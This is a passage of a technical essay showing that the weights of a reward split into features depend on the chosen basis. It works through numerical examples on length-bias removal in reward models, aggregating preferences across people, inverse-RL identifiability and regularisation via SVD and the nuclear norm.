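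In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this idea to define a distance between whole reward functions. They first remove differences that can never affect the optimal policy, then compute the correlation ρ over a chosen "coverage distribution" of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones. They recommend a distribution that broadly covers all plausible situations, and in their tests the results were similar for a range of distributions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the first step can require evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. The same caution applies to Σ, because broad coverage is of little use if the model's scores for the added situations are mostly noise.

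Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but argues that cosines are meaningful if every vector is constrained to have length 1 during training. Normalising afterwards is too late, because training has already fixed an arbitrary scale for each feature. This argument concerns rescaling, and the constraint works against shears only if there are enough people. With two features and two people, for any number between −1 and 1 there is a basis in which both weight vectors have length 1 and their cosine is that number. With three people, the lengths generally fix all the cosines. The constraint also requires everyone's reward to be equally strong by some common measure. Preference data can contradict this, since under the Bradley–Terry model people with stronger rewards choose more consistently.

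### Uses that need only the total reward

Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity in a reward does not harm an application if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. The same test applies to decompositions of a reward into features and weights.

Predictions of which response a person will choose do not change with the basis, because the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the two rewards, not on how they are split into features and weights. Predictions of a new person's choices from a few answers do not change either, because the new person's reward lies in the span of the features, which is the same for every basis. This holds as long as the fitting method adds no penalty on large weights, which would favour different rewards in different bases.

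Optimising the total reward does not depend on the basis. An agent that plans a route, or a language model in training, receives one number for each situation, and a change of basis leaves that number the same.

How a reward transfers to a new environment also does not depend on the basis. New walls in a maze change which situations follow from which, but two decompositions that agree on the reward of every situation still agree. Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the best policy for a different reward function. Even in an environment with different dynamics, the regret is at most a constant times their distance between the two reward functions, provided the coverage distribution includes the situations the agents meet. Two decompositions of one reward are at distance 0, so switching between them causes no regret.

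A learned reward can fail in transfer because the reward itself is wrong. In an example from the same paper, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice. A change of basis could neither cause nor repair this error, because it leaves the reward unchanged.

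Transferring only part of a reward is riskier. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to copy the animal's early interest in home but not its interest in water. In the basis of home and water, the home term is worth 0.2 at home. If the second feature is water minus home instead, the home term is worth 1.2 there. If the energy used on each trip home subtracts 0.5 from the robot's reward, the robot goes home only when the engineer takes the home term from the second basis.

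### Removing one component

Developers of language models often want to remove part of a reward, such as a liking for long replies. Suppose a reward model computes

r = −0.2 × politeness + 0.5 × length

The same reward is

r = 0.2 × politeness + 0.5 × (length − 0.8 × politeness)

because 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. A developer who wants to stop rewarding length might delete the second term. In the first basis this leaves −0.2 × politeness, and training on it would make the chatbot ruder. In the second it leaves 0.2 × politeness, and training would make the chatbot more polite. The politeness feature is identical in both, so checking that it has been labelled correctly would not help.

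The second basis can arise naturally. Suppose politeness and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then 0.8 × politeness is the length predicted from a reply's politeness, and the second feature is excess length. Both politeness coefficients describe real patterns: among replies of equal length, the reward falls by 0.2 for each unit of politeness, but across all replies it rises by 0.2 on average, because politer replies tend to be longer. Whether the model favours politeness therefore depends on whether we compare replies of equal length or all replies.

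*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) writes the reward as the sum of a quality score and a length score, computed by two outputs of one network, and discards the length score before training the language model. Preference data fix only the sum, so *ODIN* adds a training term that pushes the length score towards a perfect correlation with the number of tokens and the quality score towards none. If training achieved both exactly, the split would be unique up to a constant, because the length score would have to be a multiple of length, and only one multiple would leave the quality score uncorrelated with length.

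In the politeness example, that multiple is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The quality score is therefore −0.2 × politeness + 0.16 × length, which is a third answer to what remains once length is removed. This answer depends on the replies but not on the basis, because it uses only the total reward, a measured length and a set of replies. In discussing a simpler length penalty, the paper notes that the covariance between reward and length can keep shifting during training as the model's replies change.

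Ng and colleagues instead keep the wanted features and fit a new reward to them. They don't need to recover each wanted feature separately, because any invertible mixture of them carries the same information. A least-squares fit of r to politeness alone gives 0.2 × politeness whichever basis one starts from. But when a measured quantity such as length stands in for the bias, their guarantee requires the wanted features to be statistically independent of that quantity. Politeness is correlated with length in this example, so a method that met the condition would discard politeness too.

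A newer approach edits the reward model's embedding. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a language model write longer versions, and computed the average difference between the embeddings of the long and short answers. They then removed every embedding's component along that direction. Of the five reward models they studied, an older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because earlier efforts to remove length bias had overcorrected. The edit reduced both biases.

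How such an edit affects other qualities depends on the coordinates of the embedding. Suppose an embedding contains only two numbers, politeness and length, and the long and short answers differ only in length. Removing the length direction from r leaves −0.2 × politeness. Another network could compute the same reward from the numbers (politeness − length, length). An extra unit of length changes these by (−1, 1), and removing that direction leaves 0.05 × politeness. Both edits remove the reward for length, but the remaining weights on politeness have opposite signs.

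The edit has a definite result in a trained network because the network's coordinates are fixed, but it could have a different result in another network with the same rewards. Fein and colleagues suggest that some biases are hard to correct along a single direction because unwanted features are correlated with quality and with each other, so the edit may redirect the bias instead of removing it. They found no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, but *SteerRM* (2026) reports that directly suppressing activations degrades performance because the model's representations are entangled. A developer can find out what the edit does to a particular model by comparing total rewards after the edit on pairs of replies that differ in politeness, tone or accuracy.

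### Capping a component, or taking the worst one

A cap is meant to stop a model from earning unlimited reward for one quality, but its effect depends on the basis. For example, suppose two replies both have length 4, but one is blunt, with politeness 0, and the other is polite, with politeness 1. If the length term is capped at 1, the blunt reply scores 1 in the first basis and the polite one scores −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. In the second basis the capped term is excess length, so the blunt reply still scores 1 but the polite one scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. The ranking differs between the bases because the capped term contains a different amount of politeness in each.

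Capping the total reward avoids this because the result is the same in every basis, although comparisons alone do not determine the zero point from which the cap is measured. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested a cap that limits the reward to between −c and c, and found that it could reduce the exploitation of length but needed careful tuning.

A cautious developer might instead judge each reply by its worst component, so that high helpfulness could not make up for low safety. Suppose the reward is helpfulness + safety. Reply A scores 4 and 1 on the two, and reply B scores 2 and 2. The worst components are 1 and 2, so the rule picks B. Now use the features

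- 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × safety
- 0.4 × helpfulness + 0.6 × safety

each with a weight of 1. Their sum is still helpfulness + safety. Reply A now scores 2.8 and 2.2, and B scores 2 and 2, so the rule picks A. The mixed features have let helpfulness make up for safety before the rule looks for the lowest score. With learned features, a developer has no assurance that this hasn't happened.

Who counts as worst off does not depend on the basis, because each person's reward is the same in every basis. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) discusses one method that relies on this comparison, MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off person. But it is difficult to compare rewards between people. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off.

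### Medians and clusters

To train one model for many people, a developer has to combine their rewards. Averaging the weights gives the same combined reward in any basis. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that averaging and then applying an invertible matrix gives the same result as applying the matrix first. However, a single person can move the average anywhere by exaggerating.

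Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore estimate each person's weights and take the median of each weight separately, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Under their assumptions, people have little to gain by misreporting their preferences. But the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians, so mixing the features can change the result. For example, three people's weights on detail and warmth could be (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the same points that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use to show that a rotation changes the median.

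| Features | Three people's weights | Median of each weight | Equivalent weights on detail and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| detail, warmth | (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| detail, warmth − detail | (0, 0), (3, 2), (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| detail − warmth, warmth | (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |

The combined reward gives detail and warmth equal weight in the first row, more weight to detail in the second and more to warmth in the third. In effect, the choice of features determines whether the second or the third person's preferences prevail. The average is (1, 1) on detail and warmth in all three rows.

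Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the features are known, so they don't have to choose a basis. But one of their other assumptions depends on the basis. They require the average feature values that a policy can achieve to fill a box, which means that the developer can set each feature's average independently of the others. A box in one basis is usually a slanted shape in another, so someone who applied the method to learned features would lose the grounds for its guarantee as well as a unique answer.

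One could try to avoid favouring any axes by choosing them at random. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) studies a rule that places a facility, such as a library, by drawing the axes at random and then taking the median along each. Rotating a map preserves the distances that residents care about, so the random choice treats all the permissible axes alike. For learned weights, shears and rescalings are also permissible, and a random rotation does not account for them.

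The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, is likewise unaffected by rotation but not by stretching. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show this with three points spaced evenly around a circle. Their geometric median is the centre, but a vertical stretch moves it away from there. They also define a "skewed" version, which applies a linear transformation, finds the geometric median, and then undoes the transformation. They introduced it to reduce the incentive to misreport, but it can also avoid the basis problem. If the transformation whitens the features, the distance between two people's weights becomes the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards, which does not depend on the basis. For a given choice of situations, the resulting median is therefore the same reward in every basis, though the guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues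 does not apply to it.

Clustering algorithms that group people by their weights depend on distances too. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dee have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) on u₁ and u₂. Ana and Dee always prefer the same response, but Dee prefers it more strongly. Ana is 1 from Dee and 1.41 from Ben, so an algorithm that forms two groups would group Ana with Dee. If the features are instead u₁ and −9u₁ + 10u₂, the same rewards have weights (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 0). Ana is still 1 from Dee but is 0.14 from Ben, so the algorithm would group Ana with Ben.

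Steck and colleagues assigned 1,000 items to five clusters, so they knew which items belonged together, then simulated choices by 20,000 users and fitted a model with 50 hidden features. Three ordinary rescalings of those features gave very different patterns of similarity between the items without changing the model's predictions. Cain found a milder effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A change of basis left the network's predictions the same, but on average only about eight of the ten images nearest to a given image by cosine similarity were still among the nearest ten. Clustering people by their predicted rewards for a common set of responses, or by their whitened weights, avoids this dependence on the basis.

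## If the features are chosen in advance, are the weights then meaningful?

Choosing the features in advance removes the freedom to re-mix them. If U is fixed and its columns are linearly independent, UM = U only when M is the identity matrix, so a known reward matrix R has exactly one set of weights. But an analyst observes choices rather than R, and many rewards can explain the same choices. Even when the choices determine the weights, the value of each weight still depends on which other features are included.

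### Three rewards behind one behaviour

Write V(s) for log Σ exp Q(s, a′), the value of being in state s. Taking logs of the maximum-entropy policy gives log π = Q − V. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, the reward must be log π − γE[V(s′)] + V(s). Behaviour reveals π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function ν can stand in for V:

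rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

We can check this by working backwards from the last step. If the future value is νₜ₊₁, then Qₜ = log πₜ + νₜ. The soft maximum of Qₜ is νₜ + log Σ πₜ, which equals νₜ because the probabilities sum to one. So every choice of ν gives the observed policy. Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free, one for each state.

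Suppose an animal's world has only two places, home and water, and it can go to either at every step. Its discount factor is 0.9, and wherever it is, it chooses home with probability 0.71. The log odds of choosing home are log(0.71/0.29) = 0.9. All three rewards below produce this behaviour.

| What the animal likes | Stay home | Leave home | Go home | Stay at water | ν(home) − ν(water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
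| Being at home | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heading home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arriving home, and not leaving | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

In the first row, being at home is worth 1 more than being at the water, which discounting reduces to 0.9 at the moment of choice. In the second, choosing home is worth 0.9 more immediately, and the future makes no difference. In the third, arriving home gives a reward of 9, but an animal at home loses 9 if it leaves. Discounting reduces that loss to 8.1, and 9 − 8.1 is again 0.9.

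Any two rows differ by a term of the form ν(s) − γν(s′). Adding such a term is called potential shaping. If ν is the same everywhere, the term is a constant, (1 − γ)ν. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a taxi trip ends on arrival, an extra reward at every junction encourages detours. For a chatbot whose replies people rate one at a time, there is no next state, so the formula leaves one free number per prompt, which is the constant that cancels in the Bradley–Terry model.

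Economists often remove the ambiguity by assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can assume the reward of one "normalizing alternative" is known in each state. This makes the answer unique, but it can still be wrong. If the analyst assumes that staying put has a reward of 0, they get the third row of the table, even if the animal likes being at home.

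Rewards that depend on where an action leads are even more ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues proved that a maximum-entropy policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and a redistribution among outcomes. For example, suppose a step ends at home or at the water with equal probability. A reward of 1 either way has the same average as a reward of 2 for home and 0 for the water, so both produce the same behaviour. In a new maze where the same step always ends at home, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 2. Skalse and colleagues also proved that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value.

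### What a second environment adds

The three rewards in the table imply different behavior for a less patient animal. With a discount factor of 0.5, an animal that likes being at home goes there with probability 0.62. One that likes heading home still goes with probability 0.71. One that likes arriving and hates leaving goes with probability 0.99, because it discounts the later penalty for leaving more heavily.

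Cao and colleagues proved that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behavior under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. When only the discount factor changes, the actions must differ enough in where they lead that the differences between their transition matrices, stacked together, have rank one less than the number of states. Here staying and switching lead to opposite states, so the rank is 1 and the test is passed. Rolland and colleagues also recovered a reward on a grid of 100 squares by keeping the discount factor at 0.9 and changing how often moves went astray.

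These results require both agents to have the same reward, and the analyst to know how each one discounts the future. Mistakes about discounting distort the recovered weights. If an animal with a discount factor of 0.5 gets a reward of 1 for being at home, its log-odds of heading there are 0.5. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 divides 0.5 by 0.9 and reports a weight of 0.56 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume exponential discounting, although there is extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

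An experimenter who can design the environments can do better. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an agent that always acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the state. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of them. At every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent places that state on a scale from 0 to 1. One environment can offer such gambles at all states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

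Real experimenters can seldom arrange such gambles, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many fits left an error of more than 5. No maze can reveal the reward's scale or an added constant, because an optimal agent behaves the same if its rewards are all doubled or all raised by 1. The scale seems recoverable from a maximum-entropy agent only because the model sets the strength of the agent's preference for randomness to 1. Doubling both that strength and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

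Comparisons can provide information about the reward that demonstrations don't. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for the one at the start, so comparing trajectories that begin in the same place can't reveal those terms. Comparing short fragments that start or end in different places can. For example, a person who likes being at home prefers a step spent there to a step spent at the water, while a person who only likes arriving is indifferent. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under a Bradley–Terry model of choice, unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition.

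All these methods recover entries of R, so if the features are unknown, M is no more constrained than before. If R is unknown, even the span can be uncertain. A reward that never changes gives a matrix of rank 1, but adding a shaping term with a ν that varies irregularly over time gives a matrix of higher rank that fits the same policy. This is another reason for Shehab and colleagues to look for the lowest rank.

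### When behaviour settles the weights

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features "does not significantly change the problem". That is true if the features can express any reward. A short list of features can change the problem a lot, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of those features.

Take the two-place world again, with a weight a on "at home" and a weight b on "heading home". The log-odds of heading home are γa + b, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the observed behaviour requires

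0.9a + b = 0.9

The weight must be 1 if the list contains only "at home", and 0.9 if it contains only "heading home". With both on the list, the behaviour fits any pair of weights on a line, including (1, 0), (0, 0.9) and, for the third row of the table, (−9, 9). A second animal with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 supplies another equation. If its log-odds are 0.5, then 0.5a + b = 0.5, and the only pair that fits both animals is a = 1 and b = 0.

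Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give the general rule for a single environment in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A change in the weights is invisible exactly when it changes the reward by a shaping term in the situations the agent can reach. In the example, the invisible change adds 1 to the weight on "at home" and subtracts 0.9 from the weight on "heading home".

For two experts with the same reward, Rolland and colleagues proved a theorem about d known features. It requires the features to be linearly independent. Write Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² for the matrices of transition probabilities when the experts take action a, and fₐ for the table of feature values, with one row per state. Then stack these two rows of blocks for every action:

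```
[ I − γ₁Tₐ¹    I − γ₂Tₐ²    0  ]
[ I − γ₁Tₐ¹        0        fₐ ]
```

The matrix has 2|S| + d columns, where |S| is the number of states. A combination of columns that sums to zero corresponds to a change in the weights that looks like shaping in both environments. If the matrix has full rank, 2|S| + d, no such change exists and the weights are exactly identifiable.

The exception is when some weighted sum of the features equals 1 everywhere. Adding a constant to the reward is then the same as changing the weights, so full rank is impossible. In this case, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. For example, "at home" and "at water" always sum to 1 when there are only two places, so behaviour determines only the difference between their weights. Adding a third place where both features are 0 would fix the level too, but only because that place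 is assumed to have zero reward.

With "at home" and "heading home", the matrix has six columns. If both animals have a discount factor of 0.9, the matrix has rank 5 and the test fails. If one has a discount factor of 0.5 instead, the rank is 6.

More experts don't always help. Suppose the features include "it is raining" and the animal can neither stop the rain nor shelter from it. An animal that hates rain behaves exactly like one that loves it. In the smallest such world, with two states, one feature and actions that change nothing, the rank is 4 instead of the required 5. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward if the environment contains a variable that changes on its own, as the rain does here. A feature such as "out in the open while it rains" is different if the animal can take shelter.

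The test is simpler for ratings of single replies. *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, in the documentation of the software package EconIRL, derives it. The test is to subtract the feature values of one option from those of the other and check that the differences are linearly independent. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as "the question is about medicine", has a difference of zero in every pair, so the ratings contain no information about its weight.

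Choosing a few features in advance can make the weights identifiable even when an arbitrary reward is not. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. With 400 states and two experts, identifying an arbitrary reward would require a rank of 799, but the matrix had a rank of 552. They then restricted the reward to three known features: output, capital left after depreciation, and investment. The matrix for this restricted problem had the full rank of 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. However, they had built the simulated reward from those three features, so the list was certain to be complete.

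Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee precise estimates. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies people who pay attention to some features of a task and neglect others while demonstrating it. Their demonstrations provide little information about the neglected features, so the robot asks for new demonstrations that address those features.

### What a missing feature does to the others

Real lists leave things out. Let U₁ hold the listed features and U₂ the missing ones, with true weights w₁ and w₂, so that r = U₁w₁ + U₂w₂. Suppose the analyst knows r and fits weights ŵ to the listed features alone by least squares, minimising the variance of the error:

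(r − U₁ŵ)ᵀ Σ (r − U₁ŵ)

Σ is the matrix used earlier for covariances across situations. Setting the derivative to zero gives U₁ᵀΣU₁ŵ = U₁ᵀΣr, and substituting for r gives

ŵ = w₁ + (U₁ᵀΣU₁)⁻¹ U₁ᵀΣU₂ w₂

With one feature of each kind, this is

ŵ = w₁ + w₂ × Cov(f₁, f₂) / Var(f₁)

When a feature is missing, a listed feature's weight also includes the part of the missing feature's effect that the listed feature can predict. This is why politeness has a weight of −0.2 when length is also listed, but 0.2 on its own.

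Suppose a taxi driver doesn't mind left turns but hates waiting, with a weight of −0.1 per second. If each extra left turn comes with 15 extra seconds of waiting, a model that leaves out waiting time gives left turns a weight of −1.5. In a district with better traffic lights, where a left turn adds only 3 seconds, the weight is −0.3, even though the driver's preferences are the same. An analyst who used −1.5 in the second district would predict detours that the driver has no reason to make.

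Leaving beliefs out of the model has the same effect as leaving out features. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed, a model that omits this belief will make them seem to dislike bridges.

Algorithms that fit choices by maximum likelihood don't minimise squared error in the reward, so the formula is only a guide for them. They can recover the wrong weights even when the missing feature is uncorrelated with the listed ones, because the missing feature's effects then look like random choice. This usually shrinks all the remaining weights.

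Adding features reduces this problem but makes the rank test harder to pass. For example, "at home" had a definite weight until "heading home" was added. An analyst must therefore choose between a short list whose weights may include the effects of missing features and a long list whose weights the data may not determine.

### One reward, three codings

Even when the list of features is complete, analysts must still choose how to code them. Suppose a person's reward for a chatbot's reply depends only on its length: 0 for short replies, 1 for medium ones and 3 for long ones. Giving each class its own 0-or-1 feature would fall under the theorem's exception, because the three features always sum to 1. Analysts therefore usually pick one class as the baseline and measure the others against it.

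| Baseline | Short | Medium | Long | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Long | −3 | −2 | – | 3 |
| Mean of the three | −1.33 | −0.33 | +1.67 | 1.33 |

The reward for a class is the constant plus the class's weight, which is 0 for the baseline class. These sums are the same in all three rows, so the rows describe the same reward. But a reader would conclude from the first row that this person likes medium replies, and from the other two that they don't. The weight on "medium" changes from +1 to −2 between the first two rows, even though the feature is the same column of zeros and ones in both.

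The mean can also depend on the data. If 80% of replies are short and 10% are in each of the other classes, the average reward is 0.4. Relative to that average, medium replies have a weight of +0.6 instead of −0.33. The difference between any two classes doesn't depend on the coding, so a long reply is always worth 2 more than a medium one.

### Does it help to state the basis?

One can reply that a weight is meaningful when its reference point is stated. A hill's height also depends on where one measures from, so maps give heights above sea level. On this view, "+3 for long replies" is incomplete, and adding "compared with short ones" makes it a claim that can be true or false.

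For the length classes, choosing the features in advance does make the weights meaningful. Once the baseline is stated, each weight is the difference between two rewards, and anyone can convert one coding into another. But every conclusion drawn from the weights has to include the baseline, even when comparing people. Suppose a second person's rewards for short, medium and long replies are 0, 2 and 5. Measured against short replies, medium ones have a weight of 1 for the first person and 2 for the second. Measured against long replies, the weights are −2 and −3. The second person therefore likes medium replies more than the first does in one coding and less in the other. Both results are correct, because the second person gains more when a medium reply replaces a short one and loses more when it replaces a long one.

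Some weights are harder to translate into rewards because they describe changes that can't happen. In the earlier example, where the features were "home" and "water minus home", the weight of 1.2 on home is what the animal would gain by being in both places at once. That weight is correct for those features, but it isn't the difference between any two rewards the animal could receive.

Naming the features doesn't specify a basis either. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values and represents each agent's value system by weights on them. The method also learns how to measure each value, so a weight has a definite meaning only together with the learned measure. In one of the paper's simulations, which models route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's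 roads, correlations between the values make the weights harder to learn.

The reply is weakest when the choice of features also determines which reward the analyst finds. Changing the baseline for reply length leaves every reward unchanged, but replacing "at home" with "heading home" changes the reward, even though either feature alone fits the first animal perfectly. "A weight of 1 on being at home" and "a weight of 0.9 on heading home" are both correct reports of a fit to a stated list, but they attribute different motives to the animal. Skalse and Abate stress that someone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve needs the right reward, and stating the list doesn't identify it. The analyst could tell which reward is right by watching the less patient animal, because one model predicts that it will head home 62% of the time and the other predicts 71%.

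## How does a learning algorithm end up with one basis rather than another?

A program that learns features and weights returns one pair of matrices, U and A, although UM and M⁻¹A would fit the data equally well for any invertible M. Which pair it returns depends on a penalty or prior in the objective, a constraint on the parameters, the initial values, or when training stopped.

The influence of a penalty on large parameters is easy to overlook. In 2018 Plaut published a theorem about linear autoencoders, which compress data with one matrix and reconstruct them with another. According to the theorem, a trained autoencoder reveals the principal directions of its data, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. This surprised Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, as they describe in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019), because the reconstruction depends only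 on the product of the two matrices, so an invertible M cancels there just as it does in a reward. When they read the code, they found that training had included a routine penalty on large parameters, which had singled out the directions. Plaut retracted the theorem after hearing from them.

### What each restriction leaves free

Write ‖U‖² for the sum of the squares of all the entries of U. A common penalty adds a multiple of ‖U‖² + ‖A‖² to the fitting error. After a change of basis, the two terms become

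‖UM‖² + ‖M⁻¹A‖² = tr(UᵀU H) + tr(AAᵀ H⁻¹), where H = MMᵀ

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. M matters only through H. For a rotation or reflection, H is the identity, so the penalty stays the same. No other freedom remains at the minimum. If R has rank K, the right-hand side is strictly convex in H, like a bowl with a single lowest point, so only one H minimises it. Any two matrices M with the same H differ by a rotation or reflection. Kunin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for autoencoders.

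A squared penalty on the weights alone is also unaffected by rotations, but it has no minimum. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the reward unchanged but divides the penalty by 100, and one can repeat this forever. Shenfeld and colleagues use such a penalty because the features or the weights otherwise tended to become very large. In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, which limits how far the features can grow.

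A penalty on the reward itself, such as ‖UA‖², does not constrain M, because UA is the same for every M. Eldagla and colleagues penalise only the size of the reward directions, so their objective has the same value in every basis.

Constraints also narrow the choice of basis. If the features must be perpendicular and have length 1, then UᵀU = I, and M has to be a rotation or reflection. If we also require the rows of A to be perpendicular and list them from longest to shortest, we get the singular value decomposition (SVD), where the lengths of the rows are the singular values of R. A rotation would generally make the rows no longer perpendicular, so if the singular values all differ, only the sign of each feature remains free.

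| Restriction | Changes of basis left free | Free numbers with 2 features; with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every invertible M | 4; 400 |
| Any penalty on R = UA | Every invertible M | 4; 400 |
| Equal squared penalties on U and A | Rotations and reflections | 1; 190 |
| Squared penalty on A alone | Rotations and reflections, but no minimum unless something limits U | 1; 190 |
| Perpendicular features of length 1 | Rotations and reflections | 1; 190 |
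| SVD with different singular values | Sign changes | 0; 0 |
| Squared penalties with a different strength for each feature | Sign changes, under the conditions below | 0; 0 |

The last row comes from Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. Penalising some of an autoencoder's hidden units more heavily than others puts the strongest direction in the unit with the lightest penalty, the next strongest in the unit with the next lightest, and so on. They proved that the minimum determines each direction except for its sign, provided that the directions differ in strength and the penalties are not too large.

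### What the singular value decomposition does to the animal

For the animal whose interest moves from water to home, the singular values are 1.47 and 0.8. Apart from one sign, the SVD is the 45° rotation shown earlier, with the features 0.71(u₁ + u₂) and 0.71(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ is home and u₂ is water. The first weight stays at 0.85, so the printout shows a constant liking for both landmarks, even though we built the reward from separate home and water features.

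This answer is unique apart from signs, but it depends on how long the experimenter recorded each period. Suppose the late period lasts three times as long, so its column appears three times in R. The leading feature is then about 0.90u₁ + 0.43u₂, and its weight rises from 0.61 to 0.80 to 0.99. The motive that was constant now grows, although the reward at each moment is the same as before.

When two singular values are equal, the SVD does not determine a unique rotation of the corresponding features. Suppose the reward is 1 at the water early on, 1 at home later, and 0 otherwise. Both singular values are then 1, and the constraints allow either home and water as the features or their sum and difference. With real data the two values would differ slightly, and estimation noise could determine which pair the program returns.

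### One penalty written in two ways

The sum of the singular values of R is its nuclear norm, written ‖R‖∗. It equals the smallest joint penalty that any decomposition of R can have:

‖R‖∗ = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖A‖²), over all U and A with UA = R

*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows. Write the SVD as R = PDBᵀ, where the columns of P and B are perpendicular and have length 1, and D has the singular values on its diagonal. Then

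‖R‖∗ = tr(PᵀUAB) ≤ ‖PᵀU‖ ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖U‖ ‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖A‖²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because projecting onto perpendicular directions cannot make a matrix larger, and the third because the geometric mean of two numbers is never more than their average. Choosing U = P√D and A = √D Bᵀ turns all three into equalities.

The animal's nuclear norm is 1.47 + 0.8 = 2.27. None of the three earlier accounts reaches it.

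| Features | ‖U‖² | ‖A‖² | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, u₂ | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂ | 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| u₁, u₂ − u₁ | 3 | 5.72 | 4.36 |
| 0.86(u₁ + u₂), 0.63(u₁ − u₂) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1.05u₁ + 0.16u₂, 0.16u₁ + 1.05u₂ | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

The last two rows differ by a rotation and a reflection, so the penalty is the same for both. In the fourth row, the first weight stays at 0.70 and the second changes from −0.63 to 0.63. In the fifth, the weight on the mostly-home feature rises from 0.05 to 0.94 while the other falls from 0.94 to 0.05. The same program with the same objective could return either row's features and weights. It could not return plain home and water features, because no rotation of these features makes one purely home and the other purely water.

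Because the fitting error depends only on UA, the equivalence also holds when R is unknown. *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) states it for a general fitting objective and recommends the two-factor version because it avoids computationally intensive SVDs and has fewer unknowns. With enough features, penalising the nuclear norm of R gives the same best-fitting rewards as penalising U and A. However, penalising R allows any M, while penalising U and A allows only rotations and reflections. This extra restriction comes from how the programmer set up the calculation, not from a further assumption about the animal. Shehab and colleagues use the nuclear norm of the reward matrix as a substitute for its rank, so they still have to choose a basis after the fit.

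### When a penalty changes the reward

So far the penalty has only affected which description of one reward the program finds. A penalty can also change which reward it finds, and when the features are fixed in advance, that reward can depend on their units.

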